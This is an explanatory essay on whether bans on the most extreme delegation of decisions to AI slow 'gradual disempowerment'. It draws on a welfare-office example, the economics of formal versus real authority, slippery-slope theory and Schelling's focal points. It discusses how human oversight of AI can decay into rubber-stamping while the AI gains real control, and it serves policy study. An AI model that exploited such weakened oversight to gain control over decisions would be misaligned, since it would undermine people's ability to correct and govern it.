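# Do bans on the most extreme delegation to AI slow the gradual loss of human control?

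## What gradual disempowerment is and what a ban on delegation would forbid

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over society's main systems as AI replaces people in them, with no sudden takeover. The idea comes from research on the risks of advanced AI, which had mostly dealt with abrupt events, such as a terrorist misusing a powerful model or a system seizing control. In gradual disempowerment, companies, ministries and individuals instead hand over one decision after another to AI, often for sensible reasons, until people have little say in how things turn out.

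Delegation here means giving an AI system some or all of the power to make a decision. Some governments and campaigners want to prohibit its most extreme forms, such as letting a machine launch nuclear weapons or decide a person's case by itself. Such a ban prevents these extreme forms if people obey it, but its effect on milder delegation, which stays legal, is harder to predict.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

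*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that the economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well, largely because they depend on people. People steer these systems explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They also steer them implicitly, because nothing runs without human work and thought, so an economy or government can last only if it keeps people alive, trained and more or less willing. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit kind of steering matters more and is easier to miss, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

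The US economy depends on people as both consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payment for labour has taken about 60% for over a century. People spend their wages on what they want, which gives firms a reason to produce it. If AI does the work, wages disappear, and so does the spending that steered production. Investment income or state payments might keep people comfortable, but they would still have a shrinking influence on what the economy produces.

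Culture has depended on people to keep it alive and pass it on. A creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their community, which limited how harmful a lasting creed could be. That limit no longer holds once machines can write, spread and consume cultural material among themselves.

A state needs taxpayers, as well as clerks and soldiers, who can refuse orders. The nearest precedent for a state that doesn't need these people is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and so has less reason to listen to its citizens. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and policed its streets with machines would be in a similar position. Elections could continue, and politicians would still sign the laws, while AI systems advised them on what to pass, drafted the text and interpreted existing law.

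The natural reply is that these systems check one another: states regulate markets, and culture influences governments. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this will save the situation:

- Influence between systems works just as well against human interests as for them. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes.
- A rescue can move the problem somewhere else. If the state redistributes AI wealth to people who have lost their wages, those people now depend on a state that no longer depends on them.
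- The incentive to replace people presses on all three systems at the same time, so there may be no healthy one left to do the checking.

This argument is a chain of conditionals that rests more on historical analogy than on data. It requires AI to become a competitive substitute for people in nearly every role. It also requires that institutions have stayed decent mainly because they depended on people, which seems the more disputable premise. Laws, habits and loyalties may outlast the conditions that produced them, and the paper gives no estimate of how long. Kulveit and colleagues concede that dependence on people has not prevented genocide. They claim only that systems that fail to meet their people's basic needs have, so far, eventually collapsed.

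Ordinary automation falls well short of permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves that term for cases where people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of regaining it, which excludes dependence and temporary delegation. The worry is that gradual losses of control accumulate and are hard to notice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in military systems, these losses may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded authority.

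Experts rank other AI risks above this one, at least in the short run. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, including the loss of human agency and autonomy. The five they expected to do the most severe harm within five years were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization and false information. The ranking is weak evidence about the longer run, because a five-year window suits sudden harms better than slow ones.

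*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds a stage mostly missing from the original argument. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work drifts away from human values, people will start to lose influence even while they are still involved in the work.

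### A ladder of delegation

Suppose a welfare office decides who receives income support. It could bring AI into that decision in five degrees.

1. The AI drafts. It summarises the file and writes the letter, and an officer works out whether the applicant qualifies.
2. The AI recommends. It proposes to grant or refuse, with reasons, and nothing happens until an officer signs.
3. The AI decides unless overruled. Its decision goes out after two days, say, if no officer has stopped it.
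4. The AI decides alone. No officer looks at the case in the ordinary course, although the office could still reopen it.
5. Nobody can overrule the AI. Either the rules make its decision final, or the office no longer has anyone able to reach a different one.

Drafting and recommending are forms of decision support, in which a person formally makes the decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) instead sorts AI agents by the role left to the user, from an operator who directs the work down to an observer who can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

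Workplaces already delegate to AI at several of these levels. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) found that clinicians used AI suggestions but made the final decision themselves, while in the finance cases the system had authority over the decision and staff explained it to customers. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) collects thirty government-benefits cases, including Australia's Robodebt, which led to a royal commission; Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system; and the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, after which the government resigned.

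An office can reach the most extreme level of delegation without anyone deciding that it should. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes a hypothetical benefits agency that lays off many of its officials once an AI system processes every application. The agency welcomes the savings at first, but later lacks enough human expertise and is "at the mercy of the AI system", including its errors. A ban that forbids only a legal grant of final authority would not cover this agency, because no statute made the system's decisions final.

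### Formal control and real control

The ladder ranks arrangements by who holds the right to decide, not by who determines the outcome. Economists have a standard model of this difference. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority."

Their model has a superior and a subordinate choosing among projects. The superior finds out which project is best for her with probability *E*, and raising *E* costs her effort. The subordinate finds out with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she is not and he is, she approves his proposal, because on average it beats both doing nothing and picking blind. Before the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

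*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*,

where *B* is the value to her of her best project and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well his favourite serves her. The first term covers the decisions she controls. The second covers those she merely signs. Rubber-stamping in this model is no sign of laziness; it is the best an uninformed superior can do.

In the welfare example, the officer is the principal and the AI is the subordinate. If the officer properly examines one file in ten, and the system has a proposal for every file, then *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 1. She signs every decision, but the system settles 90% of them, even though on this rung it officially only recommends. A heavier caseload lowers *E* further, and Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that move real authority to the subordinate. If α is close to 1, the applicants may be well served even though the officer has lost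 control, so good results are poor evidence that people are still in charge.

The fit is imperfect because the subordinate in the model has private interests and a career to think of. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) adapts the distinction to commercial AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even when managers still sign off on decisions, and its vendor has already limited what it will recommend. Some of the control the officer loses may therefore pass to people at the vendor, so a loss of control by one office is not necessarily a loss of control by humanity as a whole.

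According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a person's signature is more than a formality only if that person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. Adding an explanation or a confidence score is not enough, because these have not reliably improved how well people and machines perform together.

Machine output can also seriously affect someone without being a decision. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, submitted risk reports on individuals. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), a Dutch court held that such a report had no legal effect but significantly affected the person concerned. The court declined to rule on whether the report met the definition of an automated decision.

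### Rules, standards and bright lines

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin 2000) describes a rule as attaching a fixed legal result to specified facts, as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour does. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves the judgment to whoever applies it. According to *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards. Near its boundary, a rule forbids some harmless conduct and permits some harmful conduct.

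Rules and standards can also be combined. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) asks whether lower courts may create subsidiary rules to help them apply a higher court's standard, and notes that the US Supreme Court has told them not to in several cases.

A bright-line ban is a prohibition clear enough that applying it takes little judgment, so two inspectors looking at the same office should reach the same answer. Campaigners for international limits on AI speak of "red lines", and *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says these should be precise enough to test. It suggests defining what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them.

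The grey area in delegation is hard to remove, even with a rule that seems clear. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a system for allocating humanitarian aid, adopts the rule that the machine may queue cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own." If an officer confirms four hundred refusals an hour, it is unclear whether the machine has rejected those people on its own.

British law has the same difficulty. Under the test quoted in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement". This looks like a rule, but it depends on the word "meaningful", which is a standard that requires judgement. The minister has the power to define the word, which could make the test clearer or only change which decisions it covers.

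A ban on delegation can protect formal control or real control. The bright-line bans in this debate mostly protect formal control, which is easy to police because anyone can check whether a signature exists. Real control is what the disempowerment argument is about, but protecting it would require someone to judge, office by office, how much thought went into the signature. A ban that protects only formal control still allows any arrangement in which a human signs, even if nobody ever contradicts the system's recommendations.

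### Bans on a use and bans on a capability

A ban can target what people do with a system or what the system can do. In the welfare office, a use ban would forbid the office from letting the AI issue refusals. A capability ban would forbid the vendor from supplying a system that can issue them without an officer's authorisation. Bans on delegation are nearly always use bans, since the same model that may lawfully draft a refusal can also send it. The system keeps that capability, and the barrier to using it is an instruction to staff or a software setting.

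In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found 127 prohibitions as of 30 July 2026, spread across statutes, guidance, strategies and bills not yet passed. Ninety prohibited a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use bans were in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. The sample includes the European Union, the United Kingdom, India and Brazil, but not the United States or China.

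A ban needs someone to detect breaches as well as binding force. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% did not specify who would do this. Absolute bans did worst, with 27 of 39 naming no means of detection. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to absolute bans appearing in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints or ordinary policing, while conditional bans tend to be part of regulatory regimes that already have supervisors.

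These figures cover AI prohibitions in general, few of which concern delegation, so they don't show that half of all delegation bans are binding. Most of the binding prohibitions address issues such as manipulation, child safety and surveillance. Three concern the displacement of judges, and none covers autonomous control of critical infrastructure. The mapping also excludes defence and laws with no particular connection to general-purpose AI. The table lists the main kinds of delegation ban, both in force and proposed.

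| What the ban would forbid | Standing |
|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | EU data-protection law, with three exceptions (*Unequal Uncertainty*) |
| The same, where the decision uses special categories of personal data | UK law since 2025; most other automated decisions are now lawful with safeguards (*Unequal Uncertainty*) |
| AI displacing judges | Three provisions across the twenty jurisdictions (Schwab and colleagues) |
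| Critical actions by AI without human approval | Indian guidelines, in "should" language (Schwab and colleagues) |
| Refusal of humanitarian aid by a machine alone | One laboratory's own rule (*AllotNet*) |
| Running critical infrastructure without human oversight | Proposed red line (*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*) |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Proposed red line; also in a Brazilian bill not yet enacted (*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*) |
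| A machine's decision to launch nuclear weapons | Political commitments and proposals |

### The question

Here, a bright-line ban on the most extreme delegation "slows" the loss of human control if it leads to less delegation below the line than there would have been without the ban. Suppose the welfare office let AI recommend the outcome in 20% of its cases before a ban on fully automated refusals, and in 60% three years later. That increase alone doesn't show whether the ban slowed delegation. It did if the share would otherwise have reached 80%, but if the share would otherwise have reached 45%, the ban sped delegation up. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to track human influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but these measures don't show what would have happened without a ban.

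The disempowerment argument mostly concerns delegation that a ban on the most extreme cases would still allow. A society could require humans to make the final decision on every launch order and every refusal, yet let AI make nearly all the decisions that lead up to them.

The ban may make people warier of anything that resembles the extreme case, because it marks that case as unacceptable. The office would then hesitate before letting the AI's decisions stand unless someone overrules them.

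The opposite answer is that a ban makes any delegation it doesn't forbid look approved. The office's managers can tell critics that a human signs every refusal, as the law requires.

Or the ban may change little, because cost and competition determine how far delegation goes. Kulveit and colleagues lean toward this view, predicting that limits on AI influence will serve "mostly as stopgaps". But a finding of little overall effect would not show why, since some offices could delegate less because of the ban while others took it as permission to delegate more, cancelling out the reduction.

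## What slippery-slope theory says about such a ban

A ban may make people warier of the delegation that stays legal (a restraining effect) or more accepting of it (a licensing effect). Either effect would mean that one decision changes the odds of a later one. Lawyers and philosophers call predictions of this kind slippery-slope arguments. Their examples come mostly from guns, free speech, abortion and euthanasia, so applying these arguments to AI in a welfare office is an extrapolation.

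### Two slopes

On the delegation slope, each handover to AI makes the next more likely. For example, a welfare office might let AI draft letters, then recommend outcomes, then send out decisions unless an officer objects. The prohibition slope runs the other way, with each ban making the next more likely. Parliament might forbid AI to decide alone, then to decide subject to an officer's veto, and finally to recommend outcomes. Both slopes can operate in the same office at once, so evidence that bans tend to spread doesn't refute the claim that delegation does too.

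*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), gives the most detailed account of how slopes work. It defines a slippery slope as any situation where decision A, which a person may find appealing, materially raises the probability that others will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. B need not be a bigger version of A, so a ban can be the first step towards more delegation. Someone who wants people to stay in charge might support a ban on machines deciding alone and, through what would be a licensing effect, make it easier for the office to let AI recommend every outcome.

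Volokh concedes that slopes would be rare if voters were well informed and had orderly preferences. Suppose 30% of voters want no police cameras on the street, 40% want cameras without face recognition, and 30% want cameras with it. The middle group can vote with the third group to install the cameras and with the first to keep face recognition out. A slope exists only if something upsets this arrangement. Volokh describes five things that can: lower costs, tolerance of small changes, shifts in political power, political momentum and changed attitudes.

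### Costs, small changes and power

Lower costs can create a slippery slope without changing anyone's mind. In another version of the camera example, Volokh supposes that 30% of the people who like cameras in principle object to the price.

| What voters want | Support while the city must still buy cameras | Support once the cameras are up |
|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | 20% |
| Cameras, but no face recognition or archive | 14% | 20% |
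| Cameras with face recognition and an archive | 42% | 60% |

A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% of the vote and fails. A proposal for cameras alone gets 56% and passes. A few years later, adding face recognition costs little, and it passes with 60%. By voting for the cameras, the people who wanted only cameras helped bring about the result they liked least.

In the welfare office, decision support plays the same role as the cameras. Before AI can recommend outcomes, the office has to digitise its files, link them to tax and housing records, turn the eligibility rules into software and fix the early mistakes. A system that decides alone needs all of this too. The only step left is to remove the officer's sign-off, which saves her salary. A ban on deciding alone puts a legal barrier in front of that last step but doesn't stop the investment leading up to it, so the financial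 case for repeal gets stronger with each upgrade.

One remedy Volokh mentions is to make the next step expensive on purpose by buying cameras that won't work with face recognition. The office could likewise buy software that cannot issue a refusal without an officer's authorisation, which is closer to a capability ban than to a use ban.

The ban also makes further restrictions easier to enforce. To enforce the ban, inspectors need a log of who signed each decision and when. Once they have the log, they can easily enforce a rule setting a minimum time per file. This resembles Volokh's main example, in which a gun register makes confiscation easier because the government knows where the guns are.

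He adds that some people think a law that everyone flouts is worse than either no law or an enforced one. If a newspaper reports that one officer confirms four hundred refusals an hour, such people may support strict rules that they would have rejected at the outset. But impatience with half-measures can also lead to more delegation to AI. A manager may conclude that a signature nobody thinks about is a waste of money and lobby to abolish it.

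People's tolerance of small changes mostly helps delegation to spread. They have limited time for politics, so they ignore minor changes or defer to the institutions that back them, and Volokh notes that reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh step in a series. Few people will protest if the office shortens the officer's veto period from five days to two, or extends AI recommendations from housing supplements to disability claims. A bright-line ban makes one step conspicuous, because abolishing the signature would require a change in the law, but the steps it still allows are as small as before. Some of them involve no decision that anyone could oppose, as when an officer gradually goes from spending ten minutes on each file to spending one.

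A decision can also change how many people are on each side of a later one. Volokh imagines an electorate in which half the voters own guns, and 80% of owners and 25% of non-owners oppose a handgun ban, so 52.5% of all voters oppose it. Then a law makes guns harder to buy, and over the years ownership falls to 40%. Opposition drops to 47%, and the ban can pass even though neither owners nor non-owners have changed their views.

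Welfare officers are like the gun owners because they have a stake in human judgment and experience using it. If the ban requires only a human signature, the office could use decision support to replace a hundred officers with five people who sign. That would shrink the officers' union and bring the vendor more customers and lobbyists. Requiring a person to examine each file properly would preserve many more jobs, and with them a constituency for keeping the rule.

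A movement's momentum depends on how strong it looks. Legislators don't know how much a vote will hurt them politically, so they judge a campaign's strength by its latest result. After the US House of Representatives passed a gun-control measure, the Brady Bill, in 1991, supporters expected further wins because the gun lobby no longer seemed invincible. A ban on automated refusals could likewise make campaigners for further AI restrictions look stronger.

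But a modest law can also reduce the pressure for a stricter one. A vendor facing public anger over wrongful refusals has good reason to support a ban on AI deciding alone if it prevents a ban on AI recommendations. The legal scholar David Schraub uses the term "sticky slopes" for cases where one victory makes the next harder to win. Blocking the modest law is also risky, since Volokh notes that refusing a first step can provoke a backlash that leads to the feared second step.

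These mechanisms are plausible, but Volokh doesn't measure any of them. He invented the vote shares, and he calls for empirical research but admits it is hard to do. Fallacy Files' *Slippery Slope* quotes a footnote in which he says he left out historical case studies because it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another.

### The reason people infer from the ban

Laws can also change what people think is right. Someone who knows nothing about peyote may reasonably take its illegality as evidence that it is dangerous, assuming that legislators consulted experts. Volokh expects this deference to be strongest where people have no firm views, trust the legal system and find the subject complicated. Automated benefits decisions seem to meet at least the first and last conditions. Trust is less certain in countries where an automated system has already caused a scandal.

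The lesson people draw from a law depends on the reason they attribute to it, which may not be the legislators' reason. Volokh's example is a camera that photographs drivers who run red lights. Some people will infer that the government may use cameras to catch people who are breaking traffic laws, while others will infer that it may record anything that happens in public. Only the broader reason supports putting cameras throughout the city, so the traffic cameras' effect on that later proposal depends on which inference spreads.

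The wording of a ban on AI deciding benefit claims without human involvement supports two inferences equally. People may infer that a person must answer for decisions that seriously affect someone's life, or that any decision is acceptable if a person signs it. If an officer confirms four hundred refusals an hour, people who drew the first inference will object because she cannot answer for files she hasn't read, while people who drew the second will take her sign-off as proof that the office obeys the law.

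The permissive reading may have an advantage because people forget qualifications. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that police didn't need a warrant to collect the numbers a person had dialled, partly because telephone users knew that phone companies recorded them. Volokh observes that over twenty years later, both sides of the debate on Internet tracking relied on the case without mentioning this reason, which didn't apply to the Internet.

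He also argues that when several laws share a feature, people remember that feature and forget the limits that vary from law to law. Rules on benefits, courts and weapons would each set their own conditions for how closely a human must be involved, but the feature they share would be only that a human is involved, which a signature is enough to satisfy.

A ban's wording can encourage the stricter reading. Volokh suggests that a simple rule can still shape attitudes despite a few exceptions, until there are so many that people no longer see a rule. A statute can make human judgment the rule by saying that a person decides and then listing exceptions, roughly as EU data-protection law does. For most decisions, British law since 2025 is closer to letting AI decide and requiring human judgment only as an exception. Stating the reason in the statute should also help, though perhaps not much, since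 people have misremembered even court judgments that spelled out their limits.

### How a ban changes what looks moderate

People often favour whichever option is in the middle, a pattern known as extremeness aversion. In an experiment that Volokh describes, half the subjects thought a mid-level camera was a better deal than a low-end one. When the experimenters added a high-end model, subjects preferred the mid-level camera to the low-end one by more than two and a half to one. Researchers have found the same pattern in mock juries.

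Suppose the welfare office's managers are considering three arrangements: the AI recommends, decides unless overruled, or decides alone. Deciding unless overruled looks like the compromise. If a ban removes the last option and the managers consider having the AI only draft instead, recommending becomes the middle option and deciding unless overruled becomes the extreme, which favours restraint.

This reasoning assumes that the managers forget the banned option. A shop can take a camera off the shelf, but a ban on full automation may keep people talking about it. If the managers still think of full automation as the thing respectable offices don't do, "decides unless overruled" still looks like a compromise, with the added attraction of being legal, and extremeness aversion favours delegation.

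Legislators choose from a different set of options. Before the ban, they might consider no ban, a ban on AI deciding alone, and a ban that also covers decisions subject to a veto. Once the narrow ban is in force, they may stop considering "no ban" and start considering a ban on AI recommendations. Banning decisions subject to a veto would then be the moderate proposal. The same psychology could therefore make politicians more willing to extend the ban and managers more willing to delegate as much as it allows. Experiments on legal limits, covered in a later section, can test whether people respond this way.

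### Reassurance

A firm limit can make smaller steps easier to accept even if everyone is thinking clearly. According to Volokh, some gun owners might see merit in registration but oppose it because they fear it would lead to confiscation. A constitutional right to own guns would lessen that fear, so they could vote for registration. He regards this as a benefit, since a useful measure can otherwise fail only because people fear what might follow it.

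An officers' union could reason in the same way. If it resists AI recommendations mainly because it expects full automation to come next, a credible ban on full automation removes its main reason to resist. This licensing effect can occur even when the union understands exactly what the law approves. How much control people lose depends on whether the union was right to be reassured. If the signature protects five jobs but very little judgment, the union has given up its resistance for too little in return.

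Volokh adds that once a right is protected, people may gradually come to support protecting it further, which could put even registration at risk. A legal guarantee of human decision-making could likewise make the union bolder over time. He doesn't say how to tell which effect will be larger.

### Vague boundaries and arbitrary lines

Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from Frederick Schauer's article *Slippery Slopes* (1985). Mayo summarises it in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*. Someone making a slope argument accepts that the decision at hand (the "instant case") is unobjectionable in itself, but predicts that it will make a distinguishable and unacceptable "danger case" more likely. In a passage on The Incidental Economist, Andrew Koppelman concludes that a slope argument is therefore an empirical claim, which fails if the first step doesn't raise the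 risk.

Schauer distinguishes slippery slopes from excess breadth, where a principle already covers cases it shouldn't. If the law treats four hundred confirmations an hour as four hundred human decisions, for example, the bad result is lawful from the first day, and the remedy is to redraft the ban. Mayo adds that a true slope has intermediate cases, and that some principle or capacity for good decisions gradually decays from one case to the next. Welfare officers who stop assessing files and lose the skill would be a literal example of this decay.

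*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) shows how a vague boundary produces a slippery slope. It places cases on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for taking some action and 0 is the clearest case against it. Courts treat two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. One court takes the action in a case at 0.95. The next court follows that precedent in a similar case at 0.9, another does the same at 0.85, and this continues until a court takes the action at 0.1. Each comparison seemed sound, but a chain of similar cases can connect two that aren't similar, such as those at 0.95 and 0.1.

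Courts could weaken a requirement of "meaningful human involvement" in small steps. If a court accepts twenty minutes per file as meaningful, eighteen minutes looks similar, and then sixteen. This could eventually lead to nine seconds per file, or four hundred files an hour. The standard can also become stricter. If the first case involves an officer who spends nine seconds per file, and the court finds her involvement meaningless, then ten seconds looks inadequate too, and then fifteen. Rizzo and Whitman stress that the direction depends on the first precedents, so the early cases under a ban may matter more than its text.

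Their analysis suggests that this ban is unusually vulnerable to slipping. They expect more slipping where decision-makers hold different theories of what a rule is for, where the accepted theory is vague, and where people can't easily observe the facts it depends on. Officials may think the human is there to catch errors, to respect the applicant or to take the blame. Each purpose calls for a different amount of attention, and nobody can directly observe how hard an officer thought.

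A number would be clearer than "meaningful", but Rizzo and Whitman warn that arbitrary numbers can also shift gradually. If the law allows the execution of murderers with an IQ of 70, they ask, why not 69? People would likewise ask why a minimum of five minutes per file couldn't be four.

Slippery-slope theorists think a line is more likely to hold if people see it as non-arbitrary. The line between some human involvement and none is non-arbitrary in this sense, and the economist Thomas Schelling would have called it a focal point. But a ban drawn there would still allow decisions that a person only glances at for nine seconds. It may therefore be hard to draw a boundary that both holds well and covers most of what matters.

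In *Slippery Slope Arguments*, van der Burg (2012) judges slope arguments "only seldom fully convincing" but says they matter most in institutions such as law, where they may shift the burden of proof. In the welfare office, managers who want the AI's decisions to stand unless an officer overrules them might then have to show that officers do overrule the bad ones. Critics wouldn't first have to prove that this would lead to full automation.

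### Whether a line drawn today will hold tomorrow

Van der Burg made the best-known objection to slope arguments in a 1991 article: "If we can stop now, we will be able to stop in the future". On this view, Parliament can allow AI recommendations today and refuse full automation when somebody proposes it.

Volokh replies that the two uses of "we" refer to different people. Those who support recommendations but oppose full automation don't control later votes. They may see the distinction clearly and still be outvoted by people who would allow more automation. A shift by a minority is enough if that minority holds the deciding votes. Rizzo and Whitman add that earlier decisions change the drawbacks of the options future officials face, so those officials may have stronger reasons to allow full automation even though they remain free to refuse it.

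This reply is especially strong for gradual disempowerment, because the ability to stop is one of the things people may lose. An office that has dismissed its experienced officers can't simply go back to assessing claims by hand. The objection is stronger for sudden, visible steps, such as removing the last signature when the law requires one and someone checks for it.

The objection also applies to arguments against the ban. A minister who opposes a narrow ban because it might lead to a ban on all decision support is making a slope argument too, and supporters can answer that parliament can stop at the narrow one. Enoch (2001), in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, argues that using any slope argument is risky. Such arguments assume that people are bad at keeping to distinctions. If so, people will also be bad at telling good slope arguments from bad ones.

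Schauer compares people who distrust their future judgment to smokers trying to quit who keep no cigarettes in the house. A ban on machines deciding alone is a similar precaution, but a weak one if it is an ordinary statute, because a later parliament can repeal it. By then the office may have spent years building everything that full automation needs.

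## The case that banning the extreme strengthens resistance below it

A ban on machines deciding alone will be harder to repeal if everyone treats it as the limit of delegation. Supporters of such bans say that a sharp line is easier to defend, and some also expect it to make people resist delegation that stays legal. Thomas Schelling's work on limited war supports the first claim well, but the second needs further argument.

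### "No gas" and "some gas"

Germany and the Western Allies had poison gas in the Second World War, but neither used it against the other on the battlefield. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) treats this restraint as a largely tacit agreement and considers what other limits the two sides could have reached without talking. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for defending forces or only after a warning. But "no gas" left nothing to guess, whereas under "some gas" each side would have had to guess how much the other thought was allowed, where and when.

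"No gas" is a focal point, an option people settle on because it stands out and each expects the others to notice that too. Schelling reports that people asked to name any positive number choose numbers such as 3, 7, 13, 100 and 1. If they have to name the same number as everyone else, most choose 1, because it is the smallest and the most clearly unique.

Focal points also help people who are making concessions. A negotiator who has demanded 60% of a sum can fall back to 50% and hold firm there. If he falls back to 49%, the other side will expect him to keep conceding. The case for 50% may be weak, but its defender can at least ask, "If not here, where?" Schelling concludes that tacit limits have to rest on differences of kind. In the Korean War, the United States used no atomic weapons, and he thinks a cap on their size would have been much harder to maintain.

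Delegation to AI is mostly a matter of degree, so it has few natural stopping places. Schelling saw the same problem in American neighbourhoods whose white residents moved out as black residents moved in. Nobody could expect the change to stop at 10%, 30% or 60%, and it ran to completion because people believed it would. He saw quotas as an attempt to replace guesses about where the change would stop with an explicit, enforceable agreement.

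A welfare office where AI settles 30% of the cases may be in a similar position. Officers who expect the share to reach 100% will look for other jobs or stop learning the work, which makes that outcome more likely. A law that permanently reserved some decisions for people could change that expectation and give officers a reason to keep their skills. This would restrain the shift to AI, but only if the reserved work takes skill, because officers who only have to sign decisions have little reason to stay expert.

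### Fences on a slope

Writers on slippery slopes call such a line a "Schelling fence" if someone picks it in advance and commits to defending it. These fences are most useful when each step changes the views of whoever decides on the next.

Suppose officers examine every file, and the office's director would accept a fall to 95% but no further. She makes that change and retires. Her successor learned the job when 95% was normal, and he too would accept a drop of five points. If each director does the same, officers examine only half the files after ten directors, though no director approved a drop of more than five points. A rule that an officer examines every file could stop this, because each director would then have to choose between keeping the rule and having no rule at all.

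Clear limits on delegation also help separate groups defend one another. Caseworkers may not care if AI replaces court translators, and translators may not care if it replaces radiographers. An employer who replaces one group at a time will meet little opposition. If they all defend the principle that a person decides, each group has a reason to object when the first one loses its role.

These arguments explain why a line might hold, but they don't show that people will resist delegation before it reaches the line. Parts of Schelling's work suggest the opposite. He imagines troops retreating towards a river, the one place where they can stop without the enemy expecting them to retreat further. The river therefore makes it safer to give up all the ground in front of it.

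The Korean War fits this pattern. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints passages from Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* describing the limits both sides kept on territory and weapons. Schelling writes that the war was "all out" within those limits.

The gas example also differs from a ban on full automation in where the line falls. "No gas" forbids even the first canister, so the equivalent in the welfare office would be a rule against any AI in benefit decisions. A ban on AI deciding alone applies only at the top of the ladder of delegation. It requires only some human involvement, which raises the same questions as "some gas" about how much, where and when. An outright breach is easy to recognise because no human took part, but what counts as compliance is vague. Schelling's argument therefore supports a ban near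 the bottom of the ladder better than one at the top.

### What a statute tells people about one another

Defenders of a ban on the most extreme delegation can appeal to the expressive theory of law, the idea that a law can change behaviour through what it communicates, even if nobody enforces it. The American legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Richard McAdams are among its best-known proponents. Sunstein's examples include laws that require people to clean up after their dogs. Police rarely enforce these laws, but neighbours feel more confident complaining because of them.

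In McAdams's version, a law changes behaviour by informing people about what others approve of. Most people want approval but often misjudge what will earn it. Legislators who want to keep their seats have good reason to find out, so when they pass a law against some conduct, citizens can take it as evidence that many others condemn that conduct. Some will then change their behaviour to avoid disapproval, even if they think the legislators were wrong to consider the conduct harmful.

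In the welfare office, several officers may privately dislike confirming four hundred refusals an hour while each assumes the others don't mind. A popular ban on automated refusals would show them that the public objects to machines turning people away. One officer might then complain, and her supervisor would find it harder to dismiss her as eccentric. In a related account of etiquette, Schelling argues that people keep to a rule because everyone expects everyone else to expect it, so breaking it brings "the pain of conspicuousness".

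This is the most direct argument for a restraining effect, but it depends on which practices people think the disapproval covers. A vote to ban refusals by AI alone shows that many people condemn those. It is much weaker evidence that they condemn refusals an officer confirms after nine seconds, and if legislators considered banning these too and declined, officers could infer that the public tolerates them. We can't determine from theory which inference people will draw, but experiments on how laws affect norms, covered later, give some guidance.

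### An enforcer, a constituency and a precedent

The limit on gas also depended on the threat of retaliation. Schelling notes that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had outlawed chemical weapons in war, but he doesn't think this explains why nobody used them. The protocol gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose, and each knew that the other could retaliate with the same weapons. A benefits claimant can't threaten retaliation, so a ban on delegation needs someone else to enforce it.

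Some supporters see this as an advantage, because the enforcer can do more than police the most extreme delegation. In *The AI Red Line Challenge*, Randolph and Rotenberg (2024) argue that an AI impact assessment has no real consequence unless it can end in a "no go", as environmental assessments can. They want the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to be ready to prohibit unsafe systems. Their model is the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths.

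An agency with this power could affect delegation it never forbids. A vendor whose system the agency might refuse has to document how it works, and the agency's staff learn what to look for. If they see officers confirming refusals every nine seconds, they can report it even if the practice is legal. This assumes the ban comes with an agency, but Schwab and colleagues found that more than half of the AI prohibitions they mapped didn't specify who would detect breaches.

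The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a 2025 article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, makes a similar argument about engineering. If developers must show with high confidence that a system will never cross a line, they will have to build better monitoring and safeguards, which should make the system safer in its permitted uses too. The article adds that this works only if compliance is hard, so a simple filter on the system's output must not be enough. A ban on fully automated refusals doesn't meet that condition, because the office can comply by employing someone to sign them.

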